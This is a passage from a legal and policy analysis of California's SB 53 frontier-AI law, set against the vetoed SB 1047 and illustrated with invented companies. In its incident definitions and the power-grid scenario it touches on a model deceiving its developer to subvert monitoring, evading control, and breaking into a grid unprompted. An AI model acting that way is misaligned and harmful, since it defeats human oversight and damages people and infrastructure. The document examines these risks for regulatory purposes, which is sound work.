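The claim of expert backing is well founded for the July version of the bill, but the report gives less support to the September changes. The exemption for information available elsewhere follows the group's advice to focus on the danger that a model adds, and the shorter list of incidents fits its advice to start small. However, the group valued incident reporting partly because it reveals near misses, and Wiener removed most of those from the list. The group also saw a case for protecting contractors, stressed the need for independent checks, and wanted thresholds that officials could revise easily. The final law is further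 from the report than the July bill was on all of these points.

The evidence for lobbying is strongest on the whistleblower protections. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had warned Wiener's team about bad publicity and leaked trade secrets. Gandhi thought some of these concerns were legitimate. Two early supporters of the bill, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, regretted the result. Far fewer people are now covered, but covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, before any harm occurs. The newspaper therefore overstated its case by suggesting that protection usually begins only after someone has been hurt.

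The evidence for the other changes is circumstantial. The September definitions closely match the Chamber's July letter, which suggests influence, but some of the requests were reasonable and Wiener might have accepted them on their merits. It is less clear who wanted the audits removed. Wiener told the newspaper that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, his office would not name the people involved, and the Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct correspondence with him. Newsom's staff may have had as much influence as any company, since Wiener publicly thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation".

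Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto, so he had good reason to bargain, and nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed the July version. The concessions did not win over the trade associations, but they may have helped keep OpenAI and Meta from campaigning openly against the bill as they had in 2024. Dropping the audits was a major loss, because they were the bill's only requirement that someone outside a company check whether it was following its own safety rules. They would not have started until 2030, so they would have cost developers nothing for four years.

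## What SB 53 requires

SB 53 added sections to three California codes. Sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code contain the duties to publish and report. Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code protect whistleblowers, and section 11546.8 of the Government Code deals with CalCompute.

### Who has duties

Section 22757.11 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. A program that only forecasts the weather would not qualify, however much computing went into it. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations.

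Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same owner. Three invented companies show how the definitions work:

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue last year | Status |
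|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 × 10^26 | $3 billion | Large frontier developer |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $60 million | Frontier developer |
| Cedar | 8 × 10^25 at first, then 3 × 10^25 of fine-tuning | $700 million | Large frontier developer |

Alder has every duty in the law. Birch only has to publish a short transparency report, report incidents, be honest about catastrophic risk and follow most of the whistleblower rules. If a company with $1 billion in revenue bought control of Birch, the two companies' revenue would count together and Birch would become a large frontier developer, even if its model stayed the same.

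Cedar's original training run was 20 percent below the 10^26 threshold. But a developer must also count the compute it later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modifications, which brings Cedar's total to 1.1 × 10^26. Cedar, which had no duties before, now has all of them. The duties may begin before the total passes 10^26, because the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training and intends to use that much compute. If Cedar planned the fine-tuning from the beginning, it was a frontier developer as soon as training started.

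If a start-up downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power, the original developer's computing power apparently does not count toward the start-up's total, because section 22757.11(h) refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". It is less clear whether the original developer must report an incident involving the start-up's version, since the reporting duty covers incidents "pertaining to" the developer's own frontier models.

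Companies decide for themselves whether they meet these definitions. They do not have to register with the state or publish their training compute, so outsiders often have to guess which companies qualify. As of January 26, 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were xAI and OpenAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

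Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which section 22757.11(c) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage more than $1 billion of property. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

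- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very large harms. A medical chatbot that gave thousands of patients bad advice would fit none of the three descriptions. LawAI pointed out that a model that threatened hundreds of lives might fall outside the definition if the deaths happened at different times and in different ways, because they might not arise from a single incident.

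The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government as well. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025), a researcher at Princeton, objected that lawful government activity can still be deadly, citing atomic tests in Nevada.

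The law also leaves out harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to that harm, and it does not count any loss in the value of a company's shares (section 22757.16).

### The frontier AI framework

Section 22757.12(a) requires each large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework and publish it on its website. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

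1. using national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. taking precautions based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and precautions before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the precautions;
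6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

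SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read it as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. On that reading, Alder could satisfy the fifth topic by writing that it does not use outside evaluators.

The developer must also implement the framework and comply with it, which gives the framework legal force. If Alder promises that outside specialists will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, skipping a test breaks the law. If Alder promises only to consider such testing, the state would find it very hard to prove a violation. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little or to use vague language. Their main reason to make stronger, more specific promises is that anyone can read the framework and compare it with a competitor's.

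A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days under section 22757.12(b). It does not have to get the state's consent or give advance notice. Alder could drop its testing promise on March 1, release an untested model on March 2 and publish the revised framework and its justification on March 31. The Attorney General might argue that the published promise still applied on March 2, and the law is unclear on this point.

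### The transparency report

Under section 22757.12(c), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. It does not include using the model only inside the company or giving it to outsiders mainly for help developing or testing it.

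The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Birch could write this in an afternoon. Its report might state that the model produces text in English and Spanish and is meant for office work, without mentioning any danger.

Large frontier developers must add four summaries:

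- their assessments of catastrophic risks from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps they took under their framework.

A summary does not have to include enough detail for other scientists to repeat the tests. Developers may put all of this in a system card or model card, which many companies already publish with a new model. The law encourages but does not require them to match or exceed the industry's best practices.

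The developer also largely decides what counts as a substantial modification. Alder must explain in its framework how it decides, so outsiders can check whether its decisions are consistent. Birch has no framework and can decide case by case.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, for example to write software or do research, and SB 53 does not require a transparency report during that time. Section 22757.12(d) partly fills this gap by requiring large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months, unless they tell Cal OES in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule.

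A developer's obligation to assess risk from internal use can come only from its framework, not from this section. The developer must describe in the framework how it assesses that risk, and must then do what it described. A company that commits to one brief assessment a year would therefore have little to summarize.

Cal OES must keep the summaries confidential and show them only to staff with a specific need to know. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, three trade associations warned in September 2025 that criminals and foreign adversaries might try to steal the summaries, and the associations also considered quarterly reports unnecessary. The concern about theft is reasonable, but a developer can limit the damage by leaving out sensitive technical details, and it can propose reporting less often.

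Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes an online portal where developers file the summaries. The portal also takes incident reports from developers and the public.

### False statements and redactions

Section 22757.12(e) forbids frontier developers of any size to make materially false or misleading claims about how much catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not make such claims about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban covers statements outside the documents that the law requires, including those in interviews and blog posts.

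A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose Birch announces that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. If careful tests supported the claim and an outsider later finds a way around the safeguards, Birch has not broken the law. If Birch believed the claim but never tested it, the statement was made in good faith but was probably not reasonable, so the exemption would not protect Birch.

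Section 22757.12(f) allows developers to black out parts of the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not give the Attorney General an express right to see the full version on request.

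### Critical safety incidents

Section 22757.11(d) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

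Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone suffers harm. If a model escaped its developer's control and did $2 billion of damage to other companies' computers, that would be an incident of the second kind. If the damage were $900 million and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because the loss would be below the $1 billion threshold and the third kind requires death or injury.

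Section 22757.13(c) requires a frontier developer of any size to report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must state the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model, and must include a short, plain description. A developer that learns more can amend its report, which partly meets the trade associations' request for more flexible deadlines.

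If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The developer must still send the 15-day report to Cal OES afterwards, according to the Assembly committee. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that doesn't require harm, so the 24-hour rule will usually apply only when someone has already been hurt and more harm is imminent, as LawAI pointed out.

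Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. The California Public Records Act lets people request government documents, but section 22757.13(f) exempts incident reports from developers, summaries of risk from internal use, and covered employees' whistleblower reports. A journalist therefore cannot use the Act to find out whether a particular company has reported an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

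### Whistleblower protection

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53's publication and reporting rules. It also may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

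The employee may report the problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix it. The law does not expressly protect reports to the press, even in an emergency. Luskin also found it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

An older statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects all employees who report a violation of the law to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority over the matter. SB 53 leaves that protection in place and gives employees new violations to report, such as a false statement about a safety test. The result for three people working with Alder's models would be as follows:

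| Person | Reports that Alder broke SB 53 | Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who tests models for dangerous capabilities | Protected | Protected |
| Employee who maintains the billing software | Protected by the older statute | Not protected by either statute |
| Outside contractor who tests models | Not protected by either statute | Not protected by either statute |

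Nobody yet knows how many people are covered employees, and a court may have to decide. LawAI thought a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff, including everyone with some responsibility for information security. This is partly because the Labor Code has its own, wider definition of a critical safety incident, under which a theft of model weights counts even if it leads only to a loss of property. A narrow reading might cover only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks.

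The San Francisco Public Press criticized the late amendments for excluding thousands of junior and mid-level staff, along with freelancers, temporary workers and board members. It noted that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. One argument for a small group is that safety staff are best placed to judge a danger, so their reports are likely to be better informed. That may justify excluding staff who maintain billing software, but it doesn't justify excluding contractors who test models.

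Critics also objected to how serious a danger must be before an employee who reports it is protected. Luskin called the threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, unprecedented in whistleblower law. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the burden, because the employee needs only reasonable cause, not proof. But an engineer may still not know whether a flaw endangers 20 people or 200, and could decide not to risk reporting it.

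SB 53 went further than California's general whistleblower statute. Wiener told the Public Press that, as far as he knew, protecting reports about lawful but unsafe practices was new. The newspaper pointed out that federal laws on aviation, cars and railroads already protected such reports, as did California's health care law.

**Internal reporting.** Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. They must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least every quarter, except with those whom a report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. Because of this difference, LawAI warned, an employee who reports a sincere but poorly supported concern may have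 no protection against retaliation if their identity leaks. All frontier developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, by posting a notice or writing to them every year.

**Remedies.** An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If, for example, a dismissed employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

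SB 53 does not mention back pay or damages. Luskin expected expensive litigation over what employees can recover, while LawAI thought they could claim damages under existing law. The law's wording supports LawAI's view, since it makes the new remedies additional to those in other California laws. The state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, but that is at most 0.002 percent of a large frontier developer's revenue.

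### Penalties

Section 22757.15 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. Some secondary sources give a higher maximum. For example, the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives $10 million for repeated violations, which was in the July 2025 draft but not in the law Newsom signed.

A large frontier developer can face a penalty if it:

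- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires, or produces one that does not comply;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. If Alder skipped a test it had promised in its framework and then claimed to have run it, it would have committed at least two violations and could owe $2 million, less than 0.1 percent of its annual revenue. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a company that publishes its framework 100 days late has broken the law once or 100 times.

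The section does not apply to smaller frontier developers. Like Alder, Birch must report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if Birch fails to do so. Birch's employees can still report the failure to the state and sue if the company retaliates.

In its findings, the California Legislature acknowledged that transparency would not be enough and that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care", but SB 53 does not require them to do so.

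### Federal and local rules

Section 22757.13(h) allows Cal OES to accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of California's. The standard can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document. It must be substantially equivalent to California's rules or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. If the federal standard later becomes weaker, Cal OES must withdraw its approval.

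A developer that wants to use this route must notify Cal OES. The developer then complies with California's incident rules by meeting the federal standard, and violates California law if it doesn't. This could make a voluntary federal guideline binding on companies that choose it. But California might learn less about incidents, because the federal standard does not have to require reports to the state. The route covers only section 22757.13, so developers would still have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports.

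The law also does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, if a military contract required a developer to keep a model secret, the contract could override a conflicting duty to disclose.

SB 53 preempts local rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025, that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not require OpenAI to undergo safety audits, but it could still regulate how its own police use AI.

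### CalCompute

Section 11546.8 of the Government Code creates a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster. In its report, the consortium must estimate the cost of building and running the cluster, suggest sources of funding, and recommend who should be able to use it.

The section takes effect only if the Legislature funds it. By December 1, 2026, the consortium was preparing for a statewide assessment of computing resources and workforce needs, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The consortium will dissolve once it submits its report. Building the cluster would require a separate decision and probably much more money.

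### Reports due from January 1, 2027

SB 53 also requires four reports from state bodies:

| Responsible body | Subject | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Critical safety incidents it has reviewed | Yearly, beginning January 1, 2027 |
| Attorney General | Whistleblower reports from covered employees | Yearly, beginning January 1, 2027 |
| Department of Technology | Whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer | By January 1, 2027, then yearly |
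| Government Operations Agency | The consortium's plan for CalCompute | By January 1, 2027, once |

Cal OES and the Attorney General must combine their information and remove names before sending it to the Legislature and the governor. There are so few frontier developers that removing names may not keep them anonymous. If Cal OES reported a single incident in a year when one company had been in the news, readers could easily guess which company it was. Preventing that could mean leaving out details that would make the report useful.

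The California Department of Technology took suggestions from the public until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It must consider federal and international thresholds and prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify. The compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify as long as companies can keep their training compute secret.

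## What was dropped and what survived

The table compares the final text of SB 1047, from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), with the text of SB 53.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train | Models that took more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall only on developers with over $500 million in revenue |
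| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None, but ordinary negligence law still applies |
| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to carry out a full shutdown | No requirement |
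| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety document | A protocol specific enough for outsiders to check compliance | A framework describing the developer's approach to ten topics |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt | To Cal OES within 15 days, in most cases only after death, injury or catastrophe |
| Cluster operators | Must identify large customers and be able to shut off their computing | No duties |
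| Oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on critical harm | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| CalCompute | A group to plan it, if the Legislature provides money | The same |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with or without harm; large developers only |

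CalCompute survived almost unchanged, and both bills require developers to write, publish and follow a safety document. Most of the dropped provisions would have let someone other than the developer judge whether a model was safe enough. An auditor would have checked the developer's work every year under SB 1047, and a court could have ruled that its precautions were inadequate. The state can now judge a developer's precautions only against the developer's own plan.

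SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in two respects. It bans misleading claims about catastrophic risk, while SB 1047 prohibited false statements about a safety protocol only if they also violated another state law. SB 53's penalties also do not depend on harm. A developer that skipped a required safety test, without causing harm or an imminent threat, would have owed no penalty under SB 1047, but it can owe up to $1 million under SB 53 if it had promised the test in its framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53's enforcement "much more lenient" than SB 1047's, which is true of the maximum penalties. For a model with $400 million of training compute, a first violation could have cost $40 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

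### What SB 1047 added to negligence law

Supporters of SB 1047 argued that its "reasonable care" standard echoed existing law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). They were right, since everyone in California already has to take ordinary care not to injure others. The bill added rules on who could enforce that standard, when, and for which harms.

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue on the public's behalf, and in some cases obtain an injunction before anyone was hurt, whereas in an ordinary negligence case an injured person sues after the injury. The bill would also have required a developer to take care before training a model and again before using or releasing it.

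The bill would also have reduced doubt about developers' liability when third parties misuse their models. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that courts usually excuse a defendant if someone else's misuse was unforeseeable. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. State courts could therefore disagree about whether an AI developer is responsible when a criminal uses its model. SB 1047 would have expressly required developers to take care against harms that a model "materially enabled", so the Attorney General would not have had to first convince a court that developers can be responsible for others' misuse.

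SB 1047 did not impose strict liability. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) considered an early draft too weak for this reason. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, a Rhode Island bill, S0358, came closer to strict liability and could have made developers pay even if they had taken considerable care.

The main objection to strict liability is that society gets many of the benefits of a useful model, while the developer would pay for all the harm. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, that developers might then withhold powerful functions that do more good than harm. Negligence law avoids much of this problem because a court can weigh the benefits when deciding what precautions were reasonable.

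### What remains without the duty of care

The veto of SB 1047 left ordinary negligence law in place, and SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present. (A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue.) Rules for defective products may also apply, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. Even if it is, those rules may not cover harm from a model that is stolen or that a company uses only internally, while negligence law can cover both.

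California also made negligence cases somewhat easier in 2025 with a separate law, AB 316, which bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. A company whose model attacks a hospital's computers without instructions can still argue that it took reasonable care.

Negligence law has limits that matter most for catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little additional reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair. Cases can take years, and a victim may never learn that an AI model was involved. SB 1047's duty of care would not have increased what developers could pay, but its requirements before training and release would have applied however little money a company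 had.

SB 53 penalizes large developers that break their own frameworks or mislead the public. ZwillGen, a law firm, advised developers that misleading disclosures could now lead to civil liability. Victims cannot bring these claims themselves, because SB 53 lets private parties sue only in whistleblower cases, according to the law firm Steptoe.

### Frameworks as evidence of negligence

A victim who sues for negligence might still use the developer's framework to show what reasonable care required. SB 1047 would have made the quality of a developer's protocol, and the developer's compliance with it, "relevant but not conclusive" to whether the developer had met the duty the bill created. SB 53 has no such provision.

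van der Merwe and colleagues wrote more than a year before SB 53 became law, but the general rules they describe give victims several arguments. If a defendant has violated a statute meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, so a broken promise to test a model might count as such a violation. Courts also give weight to a company's failure to follow industry safety standards. If four of five leading developers promise a particular safeguard and the fifth does not, a victim of the fifth could cite the other four frameworks.

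A framework can also help prove that a harm was foreseeable. A company that has published a threshold for autonomous cyberattacks will struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have predicted such an attack.

A court could, however, conclude that SB 53 exists to inform the public rather than to define careful conduct, because the California Legislature's findings declare an intent "to create more transparency". Developers could also cite their frameworks to defend themselves. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that complying with regulation normally counts as evidence of reasonable care, though it does not guarantee a successful defense. That evidence deserves less weight under SB 53 because each company writes the rules it follows.

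The finding that safety also depends on developers "taking due care" helps victims. It creates no duty by itself, but it makes it harder to argue that a developer has done enough by publishing the required documents. Ramakrishnan cites the finding in a discussion of statutes that change or add to the liability rules for AI.

The better view is that a framework can be evidence but cannot decide a case by itself. It will help victims most if the developer broke a specific promise and keeping it would have prevented the injury. A framework that only commits the developer to "consider appropriate testing" will be of little use to anyone.

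This gives companies another reason to write vaguely, since a specific promise could expose them to a state penalty and a private lawsuit. More generally, Ramakrishnan warns that fear of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because their findings may later help a plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, or specify that doing so counts as evidence of care.

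SB 1047 required documented tests and directed courts to consider how rigorously a developer had investigated the risks. Dropping its duty of care therefore also removed a legal incentive for developers to look hard for problems.

### The history of the shutdown provision

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. SB 53 contained nothing about shutdown until July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a disclosure rule. The rule required a large developer to state, in its plan for responding to incidents, whether it "has the ability to promptly shut down copies of foundation models" that it owned and controlled. A developer without this ability could have complied by saying so. The committee stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the bill would not require developers to have it.

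The July rule was also narrower. It covered copies of models but included nothing about halting a training run. It left out models outside the developer's control, which avoided the main objection from companies that release their weights.

Even this rule disappeared in September. The final list of framework topics includes "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" but not shutdown. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways the September amendments had narrowed the bill. Shutdown was not among them, and the closest item was the simplification of disclosure requirements. The committee gave no reason for the change, which may have been a side effect of replacing detailed instructions with short topics, or someone may have asked for it.

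Steptoe's statement that earlier proposals would have mandated a "kill switch" is true of SB 1047 but not of any version of SB 53. The Legislature had already dropped that mandate when Wiener introduced SB 53, and in September it dropped only the disclosure requirement.

Developers may still describe shutdown procedures in their frameworks, and a large developer that promises to maintain them must keep that promise, though it may change it later. Any company can eventually switch off its own servers, so the practical loss is the duty to prepare. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down promptly, to decide beforehand what would justify a shutdown, and to consider which essential services might fail as a result.

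### One accident under both texts

Suppose Alder, the invented company with $3 billion in revenue, releases a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations and $400 million of computing to train. A customer asks the model to cut a factory's electricity bill. Without being told to, the model breaks into the control system of the regional power grid and wrecks $600 million of equipment, though nobody is hurt.

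The model meets the compute thresholds in both texts, and Alder is a large frontier developer under SB 53. The damage exceeds SB 1047's $500 million threshold for critical harm. That threshold would have risen with inflation from 2026, but at 3 percent a year it would have stayed below $600 million into the early 2030s. The damage is below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, which does not adjust for inflation.

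| Stage | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a protocol | Publish and follow a framework |
| Before release | Test for critical harm, add reasonable safeguards, and do not release the model if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report summarizing the assessments made under the framework |
| Report after the attack | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | Probably none |
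| Stopping the model | Shut it down if the protocol calls for this | Only what the framework promises |
| State penalty | Up to $40 million if a first violation caused the damage | Up to $1 million for each violation, such as breaking the framework |
| Compensation | The state could seek damages, and the grid's owner could sue for negligence | The grid's owner could sue for negligence |

The accident alone would not put Alder in violation of either bill. Under SB 1047, Alder would have had a defense if it had tested the model thoroughly and its safeguards had been reasonable. If it had ignored clear warnings, the Attorney General could have sought punitive damages as well as a penalty. Under SB 53, Alder faces a penalty only if it didn't follow its own framework, misled the public or failed to meet another publication or reporting duty.

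Before the accident, the difference in damage thresholds matters less than it seems to. SB 53 requires Alder to plan only for harm above $1 billion, but a model that can do $600 million of damage to a power grid can probably do more, so a serious framework would address the danger. The larger difference is that SB 1047 would have required reasonable safeguards, while SB 53 lets Alder choose which safeguards to use.

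Small changes in the facts of the accident would determine whether SB 53 required Alder to file a report. If a patient died because the blackout cut power to a ventilator, the accident would count as a loss of control that caused death, and Alder would have 15 days to report it. If the model had hidden its activity from Alder's monitoring software in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, Alder would have to report the deception even if nobody was hurt.

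A lawyer could also argue that the attack must be reported as it stands. SB 53 covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and the attack could have caused over $1 billion in damage, though it stopped at $600 million. This reading would make sense for a law about public safety. But it depends on proving what might have happened, and a developer could reasonably reply that no catastrophe occurred.

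The grid's owner would have a plausible negligence claim under either text. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model under testing creates a computer worm that escapes and damages machines worldwide. They think the developer could be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. AB 316 would prevent Alder from arguing in its defense that the model caused the harm autonomously.

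A shop that lost a week's sales in the blackout would have a weaker case than the grid's owner. Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law requires care to avoid causing purely economic losses only in narrow circumstances.

### Why the compute threshold survived

Newsom's veto message criticized SB 1047 for singling out the largest models, but SB 53 also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 53 covers more models in one respect, because it has no minimum training cost.

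The imprecise threshold was probably easier to accept in SB 53 than in SB 1047 because SB 53 attaches much lighter duties to it, so mistakes have smaller consequences. SB 53 also has a loose causal test for catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that it lacks the qualifiers in New York's proposed RAISE Act, such as a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

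Developers also had no better criterion than compute to apply before training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded to the working group's criticism of compute thresholds by keeping the threshold and adding a revenue test.

This explanation does not answer Newsom's complaint about small, dangerous models, which the drafters effectively conceded. An earlier version of SB 53 included a finding that 10^26 operations "captures the current frontier" of development, but the final law omits it. The law instead acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous and may require further legislation.

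### Whether the cuts were justified

Supporters of SB 1047 claimed that it echoed existing law, and that claim can also be an argument for dropping its duty of care. If negligence law already requires reasonable care, a second duty may add more litigation than safety. Courts can develop the standard case by case, using evidence from the documents that SB 53 requires.

A stronger reason for caution was that safety tests were still immature and qualified auditors were scarce. According to the Carnegie Endowment, opponents of SB 1047 also warned that it would hinder the development of AI safety methods. For example, a rule that discouraged companies from releasing model weights could have kept outside researchers from studying the models.

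The case against the cuts grew stronger during 2025. In November, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". The group noted that several companies had reported a greater risk that their models would enable biological threats, and that several had discovered people using their models in cyberattacks. It was objecting to SB 53 as a national standard, but its argument also applies to California, because a company can fully disclose a danger and still release the model.

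Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the best basis for lawsuits against AI developers but considers lawsuits alone inadequate and in some ways perverse. Ramakrishnan calls for the government or neutral outside experts to make sure that developers investigate and reduce risks. SB 1047's audits would have moved California in that direction. SB 53 combines ordinary negligence law with the companies' own disclosures, so it leaves most of the shortcomings of lawsuits in place.

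van der Merwe and colleagues identify a related danger. The companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the risks, and the threat of liability will not restrain a company that sincerely believes its model is safe. They recommend precautions that every developer of a sufficiently powerful model must take, whatever it thinks of the danger. SB 53 does not provide these, because each company defines its own thresholds and safeguards. SB 1047 did so only in part. Its shutdown and audit rules applied to every covered model, but the developer made the first decision about whether a release was too risky.

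The cuts therefore have to be judged separately. Negligence law replaces part of the lost duty of care, but only after someone has been hurt. Nothing in SB 53 replaces the audits, though a shortage of auditors was at least a reason to delay them. The July rule on disclosing shutdown ability is the hardest cut to defend. A developer could have complied in a sentence or two, the rule did not affect released weights, and the state would have learned whether a company could quickly stop its own model in an emergency.

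## The first six months in force

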